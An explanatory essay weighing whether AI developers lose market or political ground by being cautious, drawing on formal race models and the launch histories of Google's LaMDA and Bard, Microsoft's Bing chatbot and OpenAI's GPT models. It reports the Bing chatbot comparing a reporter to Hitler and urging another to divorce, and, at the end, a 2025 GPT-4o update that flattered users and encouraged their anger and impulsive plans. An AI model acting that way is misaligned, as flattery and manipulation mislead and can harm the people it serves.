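# Do Safety-Conscious AI Developers Lose Market or Political Ground?

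## The claim that caution costs ground, and how to test it

Before each release, a company that builds AI systems has to decide how long to test the new system, which uses to block and whom to sell it to. Many people in the industry argue that competition limits how careful a company can be in these decisions. They expect a firm much more careful than its rivals to lose customers, money and influence to them, leaving the hasty firms to set the pace for everyone. If they are right, appeals to single companies to slow down will mostly fail, and safety will depend on rules or agreements that bind all of them. If the loss is small or short, companies can be more careful than they say they can.

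The *penalty for caution* is the ground that a firm loses to rivals because of a safety choice, minus any ground that the same choice gains. Market ground means users, paying customers, revenue, investment and skilled staff. Political ground means government contracts, legal treatment by officials, and influence over laws and elections. Both are at stake for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon, the US defence department, among the risks that the company disclosed to investors ahead of its share offering. Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies can build.

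### The argument and its weak step

The argument starts from the fact that safety work takes time or limits the product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI before the release of ChatGPT, lists a careful developer's expenses: collecting and checking data, testing, and research into a system's effects on society. Caution can also reduce performance or revenue, as when a developer caps a driverless car's speed or declines to build a face-recognition system.

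A rival that spends less on safety can enter the market sooner or offer more. This hurts the careful firm for long only if the rival's advantage lasts. Askell and colleagues give several reasons why it might. The first company in a market can protect its lead with patents or secrecy, its users may find it hard to switch, and it gets early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers.

Careful firms then drop out or copy the careless ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, describes one company cutting its testing to ship earlier. This improves its expected position and worsens that of its competitors, so they cut their own testing to catch up. All of them end up with less safety than they wanted and in roughly the same relative positions as before. If this is right, the penalty for caution may never appear in market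 shares, because no firm stays careful long enough to lose share.

The weak step is assuming that the gap lasts. A company that enters late can copy the leader's research, watch what buyers want and wait until the regulations are clear, and Askell and colleagues cite studies which argue that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. They admit that AI may have no first-mover advantage, and they present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios rather than a forecast. Buyers may also reward safety. Where customers can see how safe a product is, they pay less for a dangerous one or avoid it, and its maker risks lawsuits, new regulation and damage to its reputation. But few buyers can judge an AI system's safety for themselves, and some of the harm falls on people who didn't buy it.

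Companies have nonetheless used the argument to describe their own position. The blog essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's share-offering document that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own. Such statements are weak evidence of a penalty for caution, since a company that wants to move fast has a reason to blame its rivals. They are better evidence that executives believe in the penalty, and that belief alone can make companies rush. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that treating companies as driven only by profit can be self-fulfilling.

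### The race model of 2013

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the formal version of the argument. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

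A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Take the case in which nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. Against this stands a greater risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, a loss of *ε*/*n*. The two balance when

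*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

and the teams choose complete safety whenever *µ* is at least *en*.

With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, the formula gives a safety level of one half, and therefore a 50 percent chance of disaster. The chance is 80 percent with five teams, and zero with two teams whose enmity is one half. With two teams and full enmity, more knowledge raises the risk from 50 percent to about 67 percent, whether each team knows only its own ability or every team's.

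In this model, racing teams cut no corners on safety when differences in ability are large compared with what a team can gain by cutting them. The pressure to be careless depends on how much ground a team loses by taking a given amount of care, which is an empirical question about the industry.

Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to companies. The first is that the winner takes all, so a team that comes second has no business to fall back on. The second is that there are no buyers, so safety lowers a team's score without ever winning it sales. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race, in which firms compete to stay ahead and nobody reaches a finish line. Speed is still an advantage in such a race, especially when the firms are close together, but a firm that loses the lead can regain it.

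Researchers still use the model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites it to support the warning that whoever drops safety may reach superintelligence first, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a two-player race with human participants. Other theorists have changed the assumptions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) mentions a 2025 model in which a provider can enter the market only if its system is safe enough compared with the others.

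*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a more elaborate race, in which three companies divide their computing power between research, safety and customers, and earlier arrival improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule they would take 69 months. These figures illustrate rather than measure how strongly the prize could motivate companies to race, because Gan assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into research and then works out how sensitive the prize must be to speed for them to choose that share. The companies' payoff does not include revenue from customers.

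### What the International AI Safety Report cites

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, is the most authoritative recent source for the claim. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against firms that put speed first. Their example is a company that delays a model for more testing and risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

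Bengio and colleagues cite four works for the general statement: an article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, two papers on modelling AI races, and a review of safety research at AI companies with an analysis of their incentives. For the example about market share, they cite an analysis of an idealised AI race and the 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues, who decline to predict that a first-mover advantage exists. On rivalry between countries, they cite the published version of the 2013 race model.

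Judging by their titles, none of these papers presents data on customers, revenue or contracts. Grey and Segerie also take their account of the downward spiral from Askell's paper, so there are fewer independent sources than citations. The literature gives good reasons to expect a penalty under certain conditions, but only the record of actual firms can show whether those conditions hold in the AI industry and, if they do, how large the penalty is.

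### Kinds of caution, and two kinds of cost

"Caution" covers at least five things a company can do, and the claim may be true of one and false of another. A *direct cost* is the burden a safety measure puts on the firm regardless of what its rivals do. A *relative loss* is market or political ground the firm loses to a rival because the rival was less careful or acted earlier.

| Kind of caution | Direct cost | How a rival could gain |
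|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Sales forgone during the delay | Signs up customers first |
| Restricting access, for instance by a staged release that starts with a few users | Sales to everyone left out | Serves the people left out |
| Building safeguards into the product, which limit what a released model will do | Engineering work, and harmless requests refused by mistake | Attracts users whom the limits annoy |
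| Refusing a customer | The contract | Takes the contract |
| Supporting regulation | Lobbying money, and compliance if the law passes | Wins favour with officials who oppose the law |

Regulation differs from the rest because a law also binds rivals. A company that expects to lose ground by being careful alone has a commercial reason to want a rule that applies to everyone. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft, which called for regulation requiring companies to invest in reducing the risks of face recognition.

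A hypothetical example shows why direct cost and relative loss should be counted separately. A company has a new model that would earn $200 million a month, and it delays the launch by three months for testing, at a direct cost of $600 million. If the company was four months ahead of its nearest rival, it still launches a month before the rival does. If it was only one month ahead, the rival launches first and has the better product on sale for two months. The direct cost is the same in both cases, but the company is exposed to a relative loss only in the second.

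The size of that loss depends on how long customers stay with the rival. Suppose customers worth $20 million a month sign with the rival during the two months. If they stay away for a year after the delayed launch, the company loses a further $240 million; if they return after a month, it loses $20 million. If the extra testing also persuades a bank to sign a contract worth $25 million a month for that year, the company gains $300 million of business. That exceeds the relative loss of at most $240 million, so the penalty is below zero, although the company still bears the direct cost of $600 million. Executives who say they cannot afford to wait may mean the direct cost or the relative loss, but only the relative loss supports the argument about rivals.

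### Why the claim is hard to test

The main obstacle to testing this claim is the missing *counterfactual*, or how the same firm would have done had it chosen otherwise. Anthropic's revenue, for example, grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by the company's own standards. As explanations, Mowshowitz mentions a relative dip in the quality of its models, trouble over data retention with one of them, an impressive competing model from OpenAI and a possible seasonal lull. The revenue figure alone cannot rule out safety policy as another cause.

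Statistical comparisons are of little help, because there are too few frontier developers to average out their differences in money, talent and access to customers. Success can also lead to caution, since a company with a comfortable lead can wait without falling behind. The careful firms in a small sample may therefore look successful for reasons unrelated to their care.

The famous cases are a skewed sample. People remember a company that held back a product before a rival became a household name, but they rarely notice a three-month delay that lost the company no ground. Firms that abandoned caution early, as the spiral argument predicts, also have no losses from caution to record.

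Companies also describe their own motives. A company may blame a delayed launch on safety when the real reason is that the product does not work or computing power is short, because safety is a more flattering explanation. Grey and Segerie discuss the related habit of "safety washing", in which a company publicises its safety commitments while cutting corners on testing.

It is not obvious which companies count as cautious. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's legal structure as consistent with a commitment to AI safety. In the summer 2025 grades of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, Anthropic got an A− for sharing information and a D for its preparations against extreme risks from future AI, which was still the best grade in that category. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got a C+ and an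 F. A firm can be more careful than all its competitors and still fall far short of what the graders think necessary, so comparing firms can show whether being somewhat more careful than the others loses ground, but not how much ground a firm would lose by meeting a really demanding standard.

These problems rule out a precise estimate but allow a rougher test. For each case, one can ask what the company did and when, who lost ground and who gained it, how long the change lasted, and what else happened at the time. The evidence is strongest when the company loses the same business or political support that its choice affected, as when a customer it refused signs with a competitor within days. It is weaker when a company's overall share drifts over a year in which it also changed its prices and models. Political losses can be easier to trace than commercial ones, because officials sometimes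 state why they cancelled a contract, while people who switch chatbots seldom explain why. Older industries help show how long such changes last, since researchers have had time to measure order-of-entry effects there, which are the differences in market share between earlier and later entrants.

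## Google holds back its chatbot, then hurries one out

People who believe that caution hurts AI developers cite Google more often than any other company. Its researchers had a working chatbot by 2020, but its executives would not let the public use it. OpenAI, then a small company, released ChatGPT more than two years later, in November 2022, and took a lead among consumers that it still holds. This supports the claim only if safety was the reason for Google's delay and Google lost ground because of it, and both points are open to dispute.

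### Meena and LaMDA

Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, describes what happened next. Outsiders first learned of the chatbot, then called Meena, from a research paper in 2020. De Freitas's team had trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation and wanted at least a limited release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2. OpenAI had given a version of that language model to researchers but at first kept it from the public because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Google's leaders refused even a limited release.

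Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and similar programs. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). At the company's annual conference in May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

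De Freitas and Shazeer tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and asked for a public demonstration. Executives allowed experiments with Assistant but refused public access. Pichai asked the two men to stay but didn't promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found Character, whose chatbots play figures such as Socrates. Google again considered a release for its May 2022 conference. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, said the company dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused a controversy inside Google.

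### What Google was being careful about

Safety was one of Google's reasons for holding back its chatbot from the start. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until 2020, told the Journal that leaders refused to release Meena because it fell short of the safety and fairness principles Google had adopted in 2018. In November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press that Google did not want people to "produce stuff en masse without any controls". O'Brien (2023) points out in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT* that he gave that interview four weeks before ChatGPT came out. It is therefore better evidence than most of what Google's executives said later, when they had to explain why their product was late.

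Executives also worried about Google's reputation. Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler, and Google had since had public disputes with its own ethics researchers and with Lemoine. Current and former employees told the Journal that the disputes at Google left executives wary that a public demonstration could damage its reputation and its search advertising business, which supplied most of the nearly $283 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2022. A chatbot could hurt that business by giving wrong answers under Google's name, or by giving good answers that left people with no reason to click on an ad.

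Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, thinks Google delayed its chatbot to protect its revenue. He left Google in 2022 to start Inflection AI, which made a rival chatbot. In *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post article from May 2023, he denies that Google was cautious and says its managers "weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams". He gave a milder account in a later podcast, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI CEO says Google nearly launched "ChatGPT" before OpenAI*. He recalled that about half of his colleagues were "brutal skeptics" who objected that LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine search. He was competing with Google both times, first at Inflection and later as head of Microsoft's AI division.

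In its antitrust case against Google, the US Justice Department argued that the company was far ahead in AI and withheld the technology to protect its search monopoly (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). Government lawyers cited, among other evidence, how quickly Google released AI products once Microsoft started competing. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that the company had held back over "factuality and toxicity". Both sides had a stake in their explanation, since the department had to show harm to consumers and Google needed an innocent motive. The quick launch doesn't show which explanation is right, because a company that sincerely feared harm might also give way under pressure.

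It is also unclear whether LaMDA was good enough to sell. According to Futurism, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said in early 2023 that Google had hesitated because it didn't think the technology was ready for a product. The novelist Robin Sloan, who tested a writing assistant built on LaMDA, found it impressive at first and then disappointing "in a thousand little ways". Quality and safety overlap here, because a chatbot that invents facts is a poor product and can also hurt someone who believes it.

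Most likely, Google's safety worries were real and its commercial interests also favored holding the chatbot back. The case is therefore a poor measure of how much ground a developer loses because of safety concerns alone. A start-up with the same worries about toxic answers would have had no search business to protect, and it might well have given testers a limited version in 2020.

### The code red

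At a staff meeting in December 2022, just after ChatGPT passed one million users, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and so moved "more conservatively" (CNBC report, carried by Newsio, 2022). He said that the models made things up, that factual accuracy mattered a great deal in anything like search, and that bias, toxicity and safety were paramount for other uses. Pichai said that the company had to balance being bold with being responsible. Gizmodo, also covering the meeting, reported that Google had no plans to rush its models out.

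The plans changed within weeks. Senior leaders declared a "code red" that same month, according to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Employees said leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults as long as Google called it an experiment. Google scored its products for readiness in several categories. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that child safety still needed 100 percent, but that 80 or 85 percent might now be enough to launch on "fairness", Google's word for reducing bias. The team had been aiming for 99 percent on fairness.

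*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times report carried by Communications Today, describes a meeting of research and safety executives after ChatGPT's release. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told them that Pichai was pushing hard for a release and that they should fast-track AI projects. Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

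Google had lost almost nothing at this point. Billions of people used its search engine, while ChatGPT had one million users, and Morgan Stanley's lead Alphabet analyst considered people's habits a huge hurdle for any challenger. Google relaxed its standards because it expected a loss, which is the downward spiral that Grey and Segerie describe.

### Bard

On 2 February 2023 Microsoft invited journalists to an event on the 7th, where it would present a version of its search engine, Bing, built with OpenAI's technology. On the 6th Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reports that only selected "trusted testers" could use it at first. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president for search, later testified that Google had not rushed Bard out because of Microsoft. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* describes this as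 impossible to believe, since Google announced Bard less than a day before Microsoft's event and had no product for the public to try. In May 2024 OpenAI similarly presented its model GPT-4o the day before a Google conference.

In Google's advertisement for Bard, the chatbot was asked what to tell a nine-year-old about the James Webb Space Telescope. It wrongly answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which a European telescope took in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February, shortly before a Google event. Coulter and Bensinger report in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9 percent that day and the company lost $100 billion in market value.

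The $100 billion loss in market value was partly a result of haste, but Coulter and Bensinger also attribute it to the event itself, where Google did not explain how or when Bard would become part of search. Microsoft had released its new Bing the day before, and its shares rose by about 3 percent. Gil Luria, an analyst they quote, said that Google had "fallen asleep" on putting AI into search and that its scramble to catch up then led to the mistake. Nobody can say how much of the loss came from the delay and how much from the haste. The loss also reflected a change in investors' expectations rather than lost customers, and it erased only part of the 15 percent that the shares had gained since the start of the year.

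Google staff had been trying out Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that described Bard as "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it.

In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the matter told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks. She disputes this, saying that the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks to their list. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders decided on a limited launch with stronger guardrails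 and disclaimers. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former employee claims that the company took shortcuts because it was "losing to ChatGPT". A Google spokesperson calls this an inaccurate picture of how the company launches AI products.

Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Some Google staff thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. An Associated Press reporter who tried it that month found it tamer than Bing (Fortune, 2023). Google had thus lowered its own standard considerably without becoming the least careful company in the market.

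### Microsoft's Bing

Microsoft released its chatbot about six weeks before Google released Bard. Like Google's staff, Microsoft's ethicists and other employees had raised objections, warning in internal documents in 2022 that the planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off what remained of one of its largest technology ethics teams, although its chief responsible AI officer said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. In an email that month, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace argued for moving quickly, on the theory that whoever launches a product before its rivals wins in the long run "just because they got started first".

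Microsoft's chatbot soon compared one reporter to Hitler and tried to talk another into divorcing his wife. Within weeks Microsoft limited the length of conversations to reduce aggressive and creepy replies. The launch demonstration had also contained errors, including misstated figures from the clothing company Gap's earnings report. Fortune (2023) credits their discovery to Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher who published his analysis after the event. Investors had marked down Alphabet's shares over a single wrong answer while Microsoft's mistakes were still unnoticed.

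Bing is a good test of Schillace's prediction, since it had a chatbot before Google Search did. Its share of searches worldwide rose only slightly, from about 3 percent before the launch to 3.4 percent at the end of 2023 and about 4 percent in 2025, according to the web analytics firm StatCounter. Google held at least 90 percent of the market when ChatGPT appeared. It protected that position with agreements that made it the default search engine in browsers and on phones, on which it spent $26 billion in 2021. A head start of a few weeks did little to overcome those agreements and people's habit of using Google.

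Google remained cautious in search itself. In October 2023, eight months after Bing's relaunch, it offered AI-written answers in search only in the United States, India and Japan, and only to people who opted in. Bing had been less cautious, but it took almost no market share from Google even though search was Google's most valuable product and the release there was staged.

### What Google lost, and for how long

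Google's lasting loss was in chatbots. In February 2024 it dropped the Bard name and released the Gemini app, as Liedtke (2024) reports. Within weeks it had to switch off the app's image generation for more testing. The feature was meant to show a range of people, but it included them in images where they plainly did not belong. The app's growth came later, mostly in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | ChatGPT | Google's chatbot |
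|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 million users | Not released |
| Spring 2023 | About 100 million a month (estimate) | Bard opens to some users |
| May 2025 | | About 400 million a month |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million a week | 750 million a month |
| August 2026 | Over 1 billion a week | 1 billion a month |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion a week | |

The recent ChatGPT figures come from International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026), and most of the Gemini figures come from a Taiwanese news report, *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) also reports the August milestone. Comparing the two columns favors Google, because someone who opens Gemini once a month counts as a monthly user but would not appear in most weekly totals.

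The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received 55.7 percent of visits to AI chatbot websites in October 2026 and Gemini 24.2 percent. Gemini's share was up from 13.6 percent a year earlier but down from about 27.8 percent in May. Google does somewhat better in apps. The research firm Sensor Tower gave ChatGPT 46.4 percent of the market for AI assistant apps in May 2026 and Gemini 27.7 percent, and Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, treats that as the end of a honeymoon for OpenAI. OpenAI had also hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but got there about seven months late, according to 周 (2026), in *ChatGPT周活用户即将突破10亿，比预期节奏晚了半年*.

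Neither measure covers all use of Google's AI. Similarweb leaves out phone apps, through which many Android owners reach Gemini. The billion Gemini users do not include people who use the Gemini features in Gmail and Docs, or AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google Search that has passed a billion monthly users. Google may already have caught up if all these uses are counted. But ChatGPT is still the chatbot that most people choose to visit, four years after Google let it launch first.

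Search advertising, the business that Google was protecting, has kept growing. Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Google's search revenue was growing by only 4 percent a year. In the third quarter of 2026 it rose 12 percent to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Pichai said that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years. Higher prices explain only part of the revenue growth. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on advertisements rose 8 percent and the cost per click rose 4 percent, which together make up the 12 percent.

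Revenue might have grown faster without ChatGPT. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), an OpenAI manager said in November 2026 that ChatGPT handled about 20 percent as many search-like queries as Google. OpenAI counts every question that makes ChatGPT search the web, including some that nobody would have typed into a search engine. If most of these queries had been diverted from Google, growth in Google's searches should have slowed, but it sped up. ChatGPT probably does divert some searches from Google, but far fewer than 20 percent.

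Alphabet's shares more than recovered from their fall in February 2023. They closed at $99.37 on the day of the telescope error, according to ForkLog's *Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after a chatbot error*. Fox Business later quoted them at $310.52, about three times as much, and a Fortune headline in May 2026 described Alphabet as "poised to become world's biggest company" because of AI.

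Losses of skilled staff are harder to measure. Google lost two of its most valuable researchers, De Freitas and Shazeer, by holding LaMDA back, and Suleyman says that frustration over the same issue drove him out. De Freitas and Shazeer returned in August 2024, after less than three years away, as part of a deal to license Character's technology. The Wall Street Journal put the deal at $2.7 billion, a price few companies could pay. Google also lost staff by hurrying. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist who had warned about privacy risks in large models, resigned in early 2023 over what he called research censorship and "premature deployment".

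### Caution or size

Google's caution may have lost it a consumer lead that it has never regained. In February 2023 an investor told Fortune (2023) that Google and its rivals had similar money and talent, so distribution would decide the race, and that this favoured Google. Google has since put Gemini into Android, Chrome, Search and its office software, where people come across it without downloading anything. If ChatGPT still gets more than twice as many web visits despite this, either being first must have been a big advantage or OpenAI's product must have been better for much of the time.

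This reading assumes that Google could have won the public over by releasing LaMDA in 2021 or early 2022, which is doubtful. Bard ran on LaMDA after at least another year of work, and Google's own employees still thought it was bad. An earlier version might have failed as Tay did. But some employees argued that public feedback would have improved the technology faster, and OpenAI did get that feedback. Google probably lost some ground by waiting, though the delay may not explain all of the lead that ChatGPT later built.

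The other reading is that Google was big enough that the delay didn't matter much. Search revenue supported Google while Bard and Gemini trailed. Demand for AI also helped Google's cloud business, which sells computing to other companies, double its quarterly revenue in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. On this evidence, Google lost ground only in the chatbot market. That loss has lasted four years, and safety concerns account for only part of it.

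A firm without a search engine or a phone system could not count on recovering in the same way. Inflection raised $1.5 billion, but its chatbot, Pi, came out after ChatGPT, and Suleyman blames the timing for Pi's failure to become the chatbot everyone knew. Pi wasn't late because of safety, but a start-up delayed by caution would have faced the same difficulty. Anthropic also held back a chatbot in 2022, yet Claude's share of chatbot web visits rose from 2.3 percent in October 2025 to 11.5 percent a year later, without anything like Google's distribution. Latecomers with a good enough product can still gain market share, at least while the technology is changing quickly.

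A smaller firm also has less reason to withhold its chatbot entirely, as Google did. Google refused to let even outside researchers try its chatbot, so it had no tested product to offer when ChatGPT appeared, and had to fix its own chatbot's faults after releasing it to the public. The limited release that De Freitas's team asked for in 2020 would have exposed Google to little of the harm its reviewers feared and given it two years of outside testing before it had to compete.

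## Hurried launches at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI, the company that overtook Google in chatbots, has released some models slowly and others in a hurry. Comparing these releases avoids one problem of comparing OpenAI with Google, because the brand and many of the investors and managers stay the same. But the market changed a great deal between 2019, when hardly anyone paid for a chatbot, and 2025, when several large companies were competing to sell one. xAI offers a shorter comparison. It put fewer limits on its chatbot, Grok, than its main rivals did on theirs, and in early 2026 the results caused a scandal in many countries.

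### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while looking for signs of misuse. OpenAI lost no sales by waiting, since it had nothing to sell yet. Two Brown University graduates trained and published a copy of the full model in August, but no competitor used it to get ahead of OpenAI. The delay did not deter Microsoft, which agreed in July to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, before the full model was out.

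GPT-4 is a better test, because by then OpenAI had users and a worried rival. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, spent more than six months on safety work, and released it on 14 March 2023. Outside experts tried to draw dangerous answers out of the model, and OpenAI trained it to refuse such requests. During those months Google declared its code red and announced Bard. OpenAI still released GPT-4 a week before Google opened Bard to some users.

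OpenAI could wait because ChatGPT, which it had launched on an older model, kept attracting users while the testers worked on the new one. A company loses little by holding back a better model while its current one is ahead of the competition.

OpenAI was also less careful with GPT-4 than the dates suggest. The Bing chatbot that compared a reporter to Hitler in February 2023 ran on an early version of GPT-4, so Microsoft had released the model to the public before OpenAI did. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that chief executive Sam Altman told the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved many of GPT-4's features. It also alleges that when the board asked for proof, it learned that the panel had not approved some of them.

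### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which could handle text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual conference. Two months later the Washington Post reported, in an article that the Sun Journal carried, that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol to meet the May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The protocol covered catastrophic harm, such as help with building bioweapons or hacking. The tests took one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. An OpenAI spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company cut corners, as Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's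 launch party even before testing began* reports.

Florida goes further than the Post's sources. It alleges that GPT-4o needed months of testing, that OpenAI moved the launch to an earlier date after learning of Google's plans, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. The timing of the launch fits this account but doesn't prove it, since a company might launch the day before a rival's event for publicity without shortening any tests.

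The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that revenue from ChatGPT's phone app rose 22 percent on launch day and was nearly double its usual level the next day. But customers were paying for a better model, and most of them would presumably have paid for it in June or July. By hurrying, OpenAI gained only a few extra weeks of sales and some attention at Google's expense. Google could not have taken many users during a longer delay, because its Gemini app grew mostly in 2025 and 2026. With a month or two of extra testing, OpenAI would therefore have lost some revenue but probably little market share.

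OpenAI also lost skilled staff that week. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, announced his departure the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who had led a team with him on controlling future AI systems, resigned too, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike joined Anthropic later that month. Florida blames the rushed review for both departures, but the two men had older grievances. Sutskever had helped remove Altman for a few days in November 2023, and Florida also alleges that Leike's team received 1 or 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power after being promised 20 percent.

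OpenAI kept shortening its tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups now had days to evaluate new models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week to evaluate the o3 model. One person who had worked on GPT-4 recalled that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

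This faster pace did not protect OpenAI's market share. ChatGPT's share of chatbot app use fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). The whole market grew by 152 percent that year, which implies that use of ChatGPT's app still rose by about 65 percent. OpenAI might have lost more share if it had moved more slowly, but its speed did not stop Google from gaining share once Google had a good product.

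In August 2026 OpenAI slowed down again, delaying a model called Astra while it strengthened its security after a series of incidents involving AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Its revenue still jumped nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the quarter that included the delay, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. A quarterly total can hide some lost sales, but any loss was small compared with the growth from OpenAI's other recent models and its business products.

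### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 an OpenAI update caused GPT-4o to flatter people, agree with their doubts, and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. The company published an unusually frank account of the mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

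The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. It scored well on automated tests of ability and behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly measured whether the model would help malicious users. No test before launch measured flattery, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable results and launched the update because the trial users liked it, a decision it now calls wrong.

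OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday night, after seeing problems, it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Most users had the flattering model for less than five days. OpenAI promised that in future it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

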